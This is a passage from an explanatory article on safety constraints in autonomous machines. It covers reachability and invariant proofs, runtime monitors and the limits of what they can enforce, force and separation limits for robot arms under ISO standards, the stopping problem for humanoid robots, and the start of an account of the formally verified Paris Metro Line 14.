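# Hard-coded safety constraints in autonomous systems: unreachable states and checked states

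## What it means for a state to be unreachable or checked

A hard-coded safety constraint is a limit that a machine's designers fix in advance and that its ordinary control software cannot lift. These limits matter most in autonomous systems such as driverless trains, industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars, which choose their movements without a person approving each one. Engineers keep these machines out of danger in two main ways. They can build the machine so that no command leads to the dangerous condition, as a steel block at the end of a crane's beam keeps the trolley from running off. They can also let the control software propose any movement and add a separate check that tests each proposal while the machine runs and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones.

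Many machines combine the two, and the difference between them is less obvious than in the crane example. Explaining it requires a few definitions from control theory and computer science, and one small example.

### States, commands and reachable sets

A state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that matters for what can happen next. For a cart rolling along a straight rail towards a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. An unsafe state is one the designers want never to occur. For the cart, that means touching the wall while still moving (d = 0 and v > 0), but not coming to rest against it, which is harmless.

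Write x for the present state, c for the controller's command, and w for disturbances such as a slippery patch of rail. The next state is x⁺ = f(x, c, w), where the function f is a model of the machine. The reachable set contains every state that the machine could ever get into. It starts from the set X₀ of possible starting states and grows by whatever one more step can produce:

R₀ = X₀

Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, c, w) : x in Rₖ, c in C(x), w in W }

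Here C(x) is the set of commands the machine permits in state x, and W is the set of disturbances the designers have allowed for. The reachable set R is the union of all the Rₖ. Any state outside R is called unreachable. If f, C and W describe the real machine correctly, no sequence of permitted commands leads to such a state.

Computing R exactly is often infeasible. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, treats machines like the cart as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with a controller's discrete decisions, and points out that no algorithm settles every case even for very simple classes of these systems. Engineers therefore compute a larger set that certainly contains R. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does R. If it does contain some, the system may be able to reach them, or they may be in the set only because the approximation is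 rough.

With an invariant, one can prove that a machine never reaches an unsafe state without computing all the states it can reach. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. As a set I, it must contain X₀, and f(x, c, w) must lie in I for every x in I, every permitted command c and every disturbance w in W. If I contains no unsafe state, the machine never reaches one. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) sets out the proof for automated driving in these steps: the starting conditions imply the invariant, one round of sensing, control and motion preserves it, and the invariant implies the safety requirement.

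Requiring every permitted command to keep a machine safe is too strict when the machine can still choose among commands. A cart near a wall, for example, will hit it if it accelerates but can avoid it by braking. A control invariant set is a set S of states from each of which *some* available command keeps the machine inside S, whatever the disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety needs this idea because a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

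### A cart, a wall and four checks

Suppose the cart approaches at 3 m/s. Its brakes slow it at b = 4 m/s², its motor can speed it up at a = 2 m/s², and its controller reads the sensors and issues a new command every T = 0.1 s.

A plausible rule that permits any command as long as the cart is more than 0.5 m from the wall can still allow a crash. A cart moving at 3 m/s passes the check at 0.6 m, but it needs v²/(2b) = 1.125 m to stop, so even full braking from there ends in an impact at about 2 m/s. Platzer describes the same problem with two cars: by the time the following car brakes, no choice within its physical limits can prevent the crash. The bad decision was the earlier one to keep accelerating.

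Looking one period ahead does not help much. At full acceleration the cart covers vT + aT²/2 = 0.31 m in 0.1 s, so a check that only tests whether it will hit the wall before the next check would also pass the cart at 0.6 m.

Testing the stopping distance itself, d ≥ v²/(2b), is too weak a check, even though the states that satisfy this condition form a control invariant set. Under full braking, the distance left and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so a cart that has enough room keeps enough room until it stops. But after a cart passes the check at 1.2 m, the motor may accelerate it for a whole period. At the next check it is 0.89 m from the wall at 3.2 m/s, and it needs 1.28 m to stop.

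A sound check has to work out where the worst permitted command would leave the cart by the next check, and whether the cart could still stop from there:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to 0.31 m, the distance the cart covers in one period. The last term is the 1.28 m it then needs to stop, which brings the total to 1.59 m. Any command may go through if the inequality holds; otherwise the cart brakes. Platzer writes the same condition as 2bd ≥ v² + (a + b)(aT² + 2vT), which here becomes 8d ≥ 12.72.

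The formula also covers the time between checks. The cart's spare distance shrinks steadily while it accelerates, so if some is left at the end of the period, there was some throughout. Machines with more complicated motion need more care. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) simulate a cruise control whose only rule is to stay more than 10 m behind a car doing a steady 50 km/h. Without enforcement, their faulty controller breaks the rule. Their enforcer, a program between the controller and the car, intervenes long before the gap shrinks to 10 m. At 1 s, it holds back a command to accelerate because the gap is under 100 m. It blocks another at 79 m and adds a command to slow down at about 10.7 s. Some of these interventions happen between ticks of the controller's clock, when the controller has issued no command to correct.

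### Three senses of "impossible"

When an engineer says that a machine "cannot" enter a state, the word may mean any of three things.

A physical barrier can make the state unreachable. A steel buffer bolted to the rail 0.5 m short of the wall stops the cart from touching the wall, whatever the cart's sensors read or its software does. Nothing needs to be checked while the cart runs, but someone has to show that the buffer will hold. A 100 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits it with 450 J of kinetic energy, and a heavier or faster cart hits it with more. The buffer also prevents the cart from docking at the wall, because it blocks the last half-metre at every speed, even though only arriving with speed was dangerous.

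A system can also have no command that leads to the unsafe state. Suppose a cart accepts only orders to go to one of three stations, the last of them 2 m from a wall. No order sends it any closer. The states near the wall remain physically possible, though, and the cart can still get there because of a slope, a shove, a failed brake or a forgotten maintenance interface with its own access to the motor. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its writers have found every way of sending a message, and some of those ways are deep inside the system.

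The third meaning is that a proof about the software excludes the state. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains such a proof for a car that must stop before an obstacle. A safety controller brakes if the distance ahead is less than the minimum safe distance for one cycle. The proof, carried out in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, holds for any design of the controller that does the ordinary driving. It assumes a safe start, since no controller can guarantee safety for a car that begins too close to the obstacle.

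A proof can be free of logical errors and still certify a bad controller. Selvaraj and colleagues demonstrate this with a controller that looks only one period ahead, the 0.31 m check from the cart example. Their model gives the obstacle a new position in every cycle and assumes that the car can still brake in time. Some such assumption is necessary, because no controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper. But in this model the obstacle moves away each time the controller fails to brake, so the faulty controller is proved safe. They also describe assumptions so strict that the car can only brake, which make the theorem true but leave the controller untested. They give conditions on the invariant that prevent both mistakes, but no general test for whether a model is right, and they say that no common notion of a correct model exists.

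### What has to work at the moment of danger

A correct check makes states unreachable too. Suppose that for each state x in the control invariant set S, the check permits only C′(x), the commands after which the machine is certain to remain in S. Because S is control invariant, C′(x) is never empty; for the cart, braking is always permitted. If C′ replaces C in the definition of the reachable set, S becomes an ordinary invariant. Within the model, a cart with a correct check therefore cannot hit the wall, and neither can a cart with a buffer.

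A checked state is one the machine could enter, but a test made while it runs keeps it out. The two designs differ in what has to work at the moment of danger, not in their logic. The buffer depends on a piece of steel, while the check depends on a sensor, a clock, a model of the brakes and the brakes themselves. The table follows a cart that passes the sound check with no margin, at a measured 1.59 m, accelerates for one period and then brakes.

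| What goes wrong | Where the cart starts to brake | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.28 m away, at 3.2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| The sensor reads 0.2 m too far | 1.08 m away, at 3.2 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| The next check comes 0.1 s late | 0.95 m away, at 3.4 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| The brakes give 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 1.28 m away, at 3.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| The brakes do not engage | It never brakes | 3.2 m/s |

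Designers add margin for the first three faults, which makes the cart brake earlier every time. The buffer can also have faults, such as rusted bolts or an unplanned load, but an inspector can look for most of them while the cart stands still.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposes writing every safety argument as a theorem in which the assumptions and the design together imply the requirement. He expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in software that engineers have tested to exacting standards. One of his examples is a Boeing 777 near Perth on 1 August 2005. A unit that supplies the autopilot with motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then reacted to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby thinks it would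 not have been feasible to monitor that assumption, because recognising which component is faulty is the hard part of the problem.

### What a monitor can enforce

All the requirements so far have been that something never happens. A machine also has to do its job, and a check is much less useful for ensuring that it does.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the standard definitions. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A safety property stipulates that nothing bad happens. If a run σ breaks it, there is an identifiable point, after the first i states, from which no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property stipulates that something good eventually happens, and no finite beginning can rule it out. With P for the property, σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and β for a continuation:

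Safety: if σ is not in P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β.

Liveness: for every finite beginning α there is a β such that αβ is in P.

"The cart never hits the wall" is a safety property. "The cart eventually docks" is a liveness property, which no finite delay can violate because the cart could still dock later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement like "dock without a collision" always splits this way. The safety proof relies on an invariant, and the liveness proof relies on a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as the distance left to the dock.

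Fifteen years later Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far and the next one. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it must stop a run whose beginning is already unacceptable, even if later steps could make up for it. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because terminating the program does not prevent the tenth second from passing.

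*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units", because the violation occurs on a clock tick, which it can't prevent.

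For a check on a moving cart to be sound, the monitor must refuse any command after which braking would come too late. The impact itself happens on a clock tick, when there is no command to refuse. Halting the program doesn't help either, because the cart keeps rolling at 3 m/s. A physical machine with momentum therefore needs a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over and brings it to a safe stop state, a condition in which it can remain without danger. Designs that combine such a backup with a monitor and an untrusted main controller are called runtime assurance.

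*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The monitor's output must always obey the rule (soundness), and runs that already obeyed the rule must keep their meaning (transparency). An edit automaton can hold back a doubtful series of actions, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them once the series turns out to be acceptable. This lets it enforce every reasonable safety property and some properties that are not safety properties, such as the requirement that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit.

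One limitation listed in the paper is that holding actions back and replaying them later fails when the actions depend on time or need a response from outside the monitor's control. Half a second of acceleration, for example, produces a different movement if it is held back and released later, so this method mostly does not work for physical machines. Monitors can still substitute one action for another, such as braking instead of accelerating, and the shields, masks and filters for learned controllers rely on this.

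A more basic reason why checks cover only safety properties is that guaranteeing a liveness property appears to amount to solving the whole control problem. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) limits its design to safety properties for this reason. A monitor that could guarantee that the cart docks would have to be able to drive it to the dock, which would make the main controller unnecessary.

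A monitor can detect more properties than it can enforce. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that it can also detect when co-safety properties, those whose fulfilment is certain after a finite observation, have been fulfilled. For example, a monitor can report that a cart has reached the dock, though it cannot make the cart get there. Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property, whose violation a monitor can detect. Rushby recounts how two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, with plenty of fuel in other tanks, because commands from a faulty control computer never reached the pumps. "The pumps eventually run" is a liveness property, but it becomes a safety property if the pumps must run at least once an hour. By the argument of Basin and colleagues, though, a monitor that only watches will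 detect the violation when the hour is already up. Preventing the violation requires a second way to run the pumps.

### The two costs

Every constraint costs something, and designs differ most in two respects.

One drawback of a safety constraint is that it can prevent useful things the machine could have done safely. The buffer stops the cart from docking. The sound check preserves nearly all of the docking behaviour, because at standstill it allows the motor to run as long as the cart is at least 1.5 cm from the wall. However, the check can also brake unnecessarily. For example, a cart coasting at 3 m/s, 1.5 m from the wall, needs 0.3 m until the next check and 1.125 m to stop, so it could stop in time. But the formula assumes full acceleration and requires 1.59 m, so the check applies the brakes. This is a false intervention, an override or stop when the original action would have been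 safe. A check that used the actual command instead of the worst one would avoid it, but would be slightly more complex to get right. Schneider notes that a stricter rule still enforces the original one, and that in the extreme case a rule that forbids everything is perfectly safe. The term "expressiveness" is used both for the range of useful behaviour that a constraint still permits and for the range of safety rules that a method can state.

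Somebody must also verify everything the guarantee depends on. For the buffer the list is short: its strength, its mounting, and the greatest mass and speed of the cart. For a check, Goodloe gives a much longer list in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, based on experience with aircraft monitors at NASA. The rule must follow from the hazards of the whole system, and it must mean what the experts intended. A rule to keep five metres from any object in a vehicle's path, for example, is precise but may not be what they wanted. The monitor must be able to observe the quantities in the rule often enough to catch a violation. A fault that disables the main system must not disable the monitor too. The monitor must not disturb the main system, and if several monitors can each trigger an evasive movement, those movements must not conflict. The monitor's code must match its specification.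 Schneider adds that the monitored program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. The backup controller needs verifying as well.

Once this work is done, the main controller does not have to be verified. Designers usually choose a check because the main controller is too complicated to verify, learns, or changes with every update.

The cart's safe set can be written in one line of algebra, but most machines have no such formula. Schoellig and colleagues describe a standard method that finds the largest possible safe set by computing over a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, while a drone with twelve variables for position, attitude and their rates of change would need 10²⁴. Methods that need less computation generally find a smaller safe set, so the machine brakes, turns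 back or stops in places where it could have carried on. Abate and colleagues describe the same tradeoff. In their account, the monitor raises fewer faults against a main controller that is working correctly if more work goes into the backup controller's safe region beforehand and the predictions made while the machine runs are tighter.

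## Robot arms beside people: limited force or monitored distance

Most industrial robot arms work behind a fence. While the gate is shut, no command can bring the arm into contact with a person, but the fence also prevents people and the arm from sharing tasks. Two other methods let people work beside the arm. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, but not hard enough to hurt them. Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot slow down or stop before a person can reach it.

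Companies have a commercial reason to remove the fences around robot arms. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites studies in which people and robots working together needed up to 50% less time per cycle than people alone.

Both methods fall under ISO 10218-2 (2025), the international safety standard for industrial robot installations. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella and colleagues note that the contact limits moved into the new edition unchanged. The standard now applies the term "collaborative" only to whole applications, not to robots themselves, since an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver.

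### Design first, then safeguards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the general standard on reducing the risks of machinery, sets the order in which designers apply protective measures. They first remove hazards through the design, for example with a lighter arm or rounder edges. They then add safeguards, such as fences and sensors, against the hazards that remain. They use warnings and instructions last. *Humanoid robots*, a set of lecture slides (Hoffmann, 2024), shows the same three steps in the standard for robot arms. Each step is less dependable than the one before, because safeguards have to work and people have to read and remember warnings.

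The order does not exactly match the distinction between unreachable and checked states. A fence is a safeguard, but it physically blocks contact, like the buffer in front of the cart. The contents of ISO 10218-1 (2025), the companion standard for the robot itself, list mechanical, electromechanical and software-based limits on an arm's motion under one heading.

### How fast a robot may hit someone

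Power and force limiting starts from the largest force that a part of the body can take and works back to a speed. The model behind it treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then the two masses have lost this much kinetic energy:

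½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The lost energy is now in the spring. A spring pressed with force F holds F²/(2k), so

½μv² = F²/(2k), and therefore v = F/√(μk)

When F is set to the limit for the body part, v is the highest permitted contact speed. Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot and the person then bounce apart or stay together, because the force has already peaked.

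The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. The pressure in those tests was slow and steady. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 doubles the limits, except on the skull, forehead and face.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest: 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. A brief contact may therefore reach F = 280 N, with k = 25,000 N/m. If the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, then μ = 10 × 40/50 = 8 kg and

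v = 280/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

At that speed the spring takes up about 1.6 J and gives way by 11 mm.

Hands and fingers have the same 140 N limit but are stiffer, at 75 N/mm, and much lighter, at 0.6 kg. A free hand is easily knocked aside, so the formula lets the robot move faster. A hand trapped against a table cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues treat this case by making m_H infinite, so that μ equals the robot's whole effective mass. For the 10 kg robot the permitted speeds are:

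| Body part | Free to recoil, doubled limit | Trapped, basic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand or fingers | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

For the trapped case, the specification instead lowers the force limit but leaves the recoiling mass in the equation, as Zanella and colleagues explain. For a hand, that would allow 0.68 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts about 590 N on a hand that is actually trapped, more than four times the limit.

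The specification is also unclear about which contacts qualify for the doubled limit. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, found that the specification contains two sets of definitions. One depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also mentions how long the contact lasts. Measuring devices apply the doubled limit to the first peak even when the body part is trapped. The choice of interpretation changes the permitted speed by a factor of two.

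The robot's effective mass and the contact area are also uncertain. ISO/TS 15066 sets the effective mass at half the robot's moving mass plus the load, but the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues show that the fixed value is usually too cautious and in some poses not cautious enough. Contact area matters because the same force hurts more through a smaller surface. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory tests on tissue in which sharp or edged tools damaged skin at forces within the limits.

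### Measured collisions and lost speed

In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) recorded 2,250 collisions between three robots and a measuring device that imitated the back of a hand. Two of the robots, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, were made to work beside people, and the third was a conventional industrial arm weighing about 255 kg. Soft padding lowered the impact force of brief collisions by about 40%. In some set-ups, a robot could move at four times the speed given by the formula and stay within the force limit.

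They also extended the formula to include the padding, which absorbs energy of its own:

½μv² = F²/(2k) + ½k_s d²

Here k_s is the stiffness of the pad and d is how far it can compress. A pad that compresses by 16 mm raises the permitted speed of the UR10e against a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s under the 140 N limit. The pad needs no sensor or software, like the buffer on the cart's rail. But the measured forces also varied with the direction of impact and with how each robot reacted, so Svarny and colleagues recommend measuring every installation on site.

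A robot must move much more slowly when its sensors cannot identify what it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a small research arm, the Franka Emika Panda. If its sensors could tell that only a chest that was free to move was in the way, the arm could average 1.55 m/s. For a hand that was free to move, it could average 2.21 m/s. Assuming the fixed effective mass and that the hand might be trapped reduces the hand limit to 14% of that speed. An arm that cannot distinguish body parts has to treat every contact as a blow to the face, which limits it to about 0.10 m/s. Most industrial installations have no such sensors and run their robots at reduced speed.

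### Weak motors or a monitored limit

An arm could be built with motors too weak to press harder than 140 N and gears too slow to exceed 0.63 m/s, so that no software fault could push it past either limit. Its use would be limited, because 140 N is the weight of 14 kg and the motors have to hold up the arm as well as its load. Wheeled robots that push carts have less trouble with this. The founder of Cobot, which makes such robots, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that they move at walking speed, lack a crushing grip and need little energy for the job.

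Most arms that work beside people can exert more force than the limits allow, and a control function restrains them. The UR10e can carry 12.5 kg. One of its safety presets limits tool force to 120 N and speed to 0.75 m/s, while the least restrictive allows 250 N and 5 m/s. The KUKA iiwa measures the torque in each joint and stops when the torque from an outside push exceeds a chosen value. Svarny and colleagues either set this value to 10 Nm or switched the stop off. At the 10 Nm setting, a push 0.8 m from a joint triggers the stop at 12.5 N, but a push 0.1 m from the joint must reach 100 N.

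So "force-limited" can describe a robot that cannot press hard or one that a monitor stops when it does. The second is a checked design. Hoffmann quotes a requirement that such control functions meet "performance level d" with a specified internal structure. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, that level means the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

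Even a reliable force monitor acts too late to limit the force of the initial impact. The force peaks about 28 ms after contact in the chest example and after about 4 ms for a free hand, while the UR10e's 0.75 m/s preset allows 300 ms for stopping. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments confirming that stopping on contact hardly lowers the initial peak and mainly reduces the squeeze that follows. The speed limit already in effect before contact provides the protection against the initial peak.

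The standard also offers a simpler reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. By the formula, an arm with an effective mass of 100 kg would press a trapped hand with about 685 N.

### How far away a robot must stop

Speed and separation monitoring requires the gap between person and robot to stay above a protective distance:

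S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- S_h, how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped
- S_r, how far the robot travels during its reaction time T_r, which covers detecting the person, processing the signal and triggering the stop
- S_s, how far it travels during its stopping time T_s
- C, how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor notices
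- Z_d, the uncertainty in the person's measured position
- Z_r, the uncertainty in the robot's own position

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 s. The person covers S_h = 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers S_r = 0.10 m and then S_s = 0.15 m, half of what it would cover at full speed. With perfect sensors the protective distance is 0.89 m, most of it due to the person's walking. Plausible sensor faults add more than half a metre:

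| Change | Added distance | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors | none | 0.89 m |
| The camera image arrives 0.1 s late | 0.26 m | 1.15 m |
| The person's position is uncertain by 10 cm | 0.10 m | 1.25 m |
| The robot's position is uncertain by 1 cm | 0.01 m | 1.26 m |
| An arm can reach in 20 cm unnoticed | 0.20 m | 1.46 m |

In a case on Hoffmann's slides, the calculated distance is 1.17 m. But the system tracked only the robot's base, so the designers had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m, for a total of 1.97 m.

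Monitoring distance applies the cart's stopping-distance check to two moving bodies, the arm and a person, and it works only if the person stays below a certain speed. Someone who runs toward the arm at 3 m/s from 0.89 m away reaches it while it is still moving at almost 0.6 m/s. The method also counts a stationary arm as safe, even though a person who walks into it may be hurt.

The simplest version is a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. Continuous tracking loses less work time, because the robot can slow down gradually. With the same braking power, the robot in the example could still move at about 0.5 m/s when the person is half a metre away. Thumm and colleagues report that such methods let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the sensors measure the person's pose continuously.

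Because the robot stops before contact, its weight and padding hardly matter. Hoffmann asks whether this approach needs a special collaborative robot at all, though the robot's braking times and speeds must still be dependable. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced certification of an arm that works without a fence, moves at up to 10 m/s and slows down when its built-in proximity sensors detect something. With the reaction and stopping times in the example, such an arm would need a gap of more than 3 m at 10 m/s, so it can use its top speed only when nobody is near.

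Detecting people is the hard part. Hoffmann warns that 99.9% reliability is not good enough for a learned vision system. If a robot meets a person ten times an hour and fails to detect the person in one encounter out of a thousand, it fails once every hundred hours on average, while performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Thumm and colleagues combine the two methods in a shield for robot arms whose main controller may be learned. In every control cycle, the shield plans the next short movement followed by a braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere the person's limbs could be by the end of that plan, assuming they move at up to 1.6 m/s. If contact is impossible, the arm moves at full speed. If contact is possible, the shield checks the arm's energy against a limit that depends on whether the arm could trap the person. When a plan fails, the arm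 carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The arm starts at rest, so it always has such a manoeuvre available. In their experiments, the arm stayed within the contact limits and worked considerably faster than under earlier methods. The guarantee assumes known bounds on the sensors' error and delay. In the tests, a motion-tracking system supplied the person's position.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

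All of these designs end by bringing the arm to rest. Svarny and colleagues list the standard ways to do this. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop brakes under power and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop brakes and leaves the power on. Any of these usually leaves an arm bolted to the floor in a safe state. The main exception is when a person is pinned under the arm, because stopping it does not release them. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving the arm without drive power.

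A two-legged robot has no such state while it is standing. Its motors must constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Nathan Bivans, technology chief of a company that sells robot safety controllers, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop in mid-stride may cause more harm than the hazard that triggered it. The energy of a fall supports his concern. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 J. The limit for chest contact in the earlier example was 1.6 J. A person underneath would not absorb all the energy of the fall, but a small fraction of it would exceed that limit.

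Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding an external safety controller to the company's third-generation Digit robot. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell over, so the safeguard had created a new hazard. Agility then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which, according to heise online, keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and its customers have run Digit behind barriers.

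A humanoid can reach a safe stop state, such as sitting or lying on the floor, but only through a controlled movement. Its backup controller must keep the robot balanced, and the power, joints and sensors must work until the movement ends. The protective distance must also allow for the time this takes. If sitting down takes two seconds after a reaction time of 0.1 s, an approaching person covers almost 3.4 m in that time.

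Existing standards do not close this gap. ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots. The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover robots steered entirely by a human driver. Part 1 covers the robots, and a separate Part 2 will cover their installation.

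According to ZDNet Korea's *“휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다”…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the project was formally approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for May 2028. It had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that ISO's member countries would vote on it afterwards.

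China has moved faster, with different rules. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes the country's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Keeping to that speed limits how hard a walking robot can bump into someone, but it does little about a fall, in which the head of a rigid 1.81 m robot would reach the floor at about 7 m/s.

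Developers have proposed several answers in the meantime. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it uses sensors and learned algorithms to detect people, then stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Neura Robotics' founder told Mint that if a knee joint in the company's 80 kg humanoid stops responding and the robot cannot recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate mounts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, so that it does not tip over. Stopping is therefore a safe state again, but the robot cannot handle stairs or rough ground.

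Research on falling helps with only part of the problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes an algorithm that predicts a loss of balance more than a second ahead, which may be enough time to step or crouch. It also describes a library of protective falls that a robot can choose from while falling. Stepping, crouching and protective falls all need motors that still respond. The review also finds that safety standards lag behind the technology.

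Bivans would replace the single emergency stop with graded responses, in which the robot slows down, changes its route or pauses according to the risk. This should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also makes the safety system more complicated, because the system must assess the robot's surroundings as well as its balance.

Keeping a distance is harder for a humanoid than for a delivery robot, which can avoid everything. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained in Tech Briefs (2025) that a humanoid's job is to touch things. Agility therefore aims for what it calls cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but do not handle the same object at the same time. Digit 5 relies on learned detection to tell a person from a box. Agility acknowledges that it must measure how often such models fail and monitor whether their performance drifts after delivery. A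 separate safety controller triggers the stop or the crouch, but it cannot respond to a person the detector has missed.

techAU reports that Agility expects to give its first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year, some months before ISO 25785-1 is due.

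## The driverless Paris metro: safety proved before service

A metro train is easier to keep safe than a humanoid robot. It moves only along its track, its designers know its length and how it brakes, and it can normally stop without creating a new danger. Before Paris Metro Line 14 opened with driverless trains in October 1998, its engineers proved mathematically that the safety software matched its formal specification. According to Abrial's *Formal Methods*, the line was 8.5 km long, and its 17 trains ran 115 seconds apart and carried 350,000 passengers a day.

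RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had learned the limits of testing from an earlier project, a train control system called SACEM for the suburban line RER A. In *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) recounts that the software had already completed validation when track trials revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then tried to prove the finished program correct. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, writes that the experts found about twenty design errors, at great expense to RATP.

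For Line 14, RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), to build the proof along with the program. It chose the B method, invented by Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the SACEM experts. A five-year, €3 million programme produced a supporting tool, Atelier B, according to Atelier B's *the big picture* (2021). RATP shared the cost with the French railways and a transport research institute.

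### One train per section

A program in B begins as an abstract machine, which mathematically describes a state, an invariant, a starting condition and the operations that may change the state. Engineers then refine the machine step by step, replacing abstract descriptions with concrete data, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each stage, the Atelier B software generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved before the stage counts as correct.

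A small example shows the whole process. Divide a line into numbered sections, and let occ(t) be the set of sections that train t occupies. A train straddling a boundary occupies two. The invariant is that no two trains share a section:

occ(t) ∩ occ(u) = ∅ for all trains t ≠ u

The machine has two operations:

- enter(t, s): if section s is free, either add s to occ(t) or refuse; if s is occupied, refuse
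- leave(t, s): if t occupies s, remove s from occ(t)

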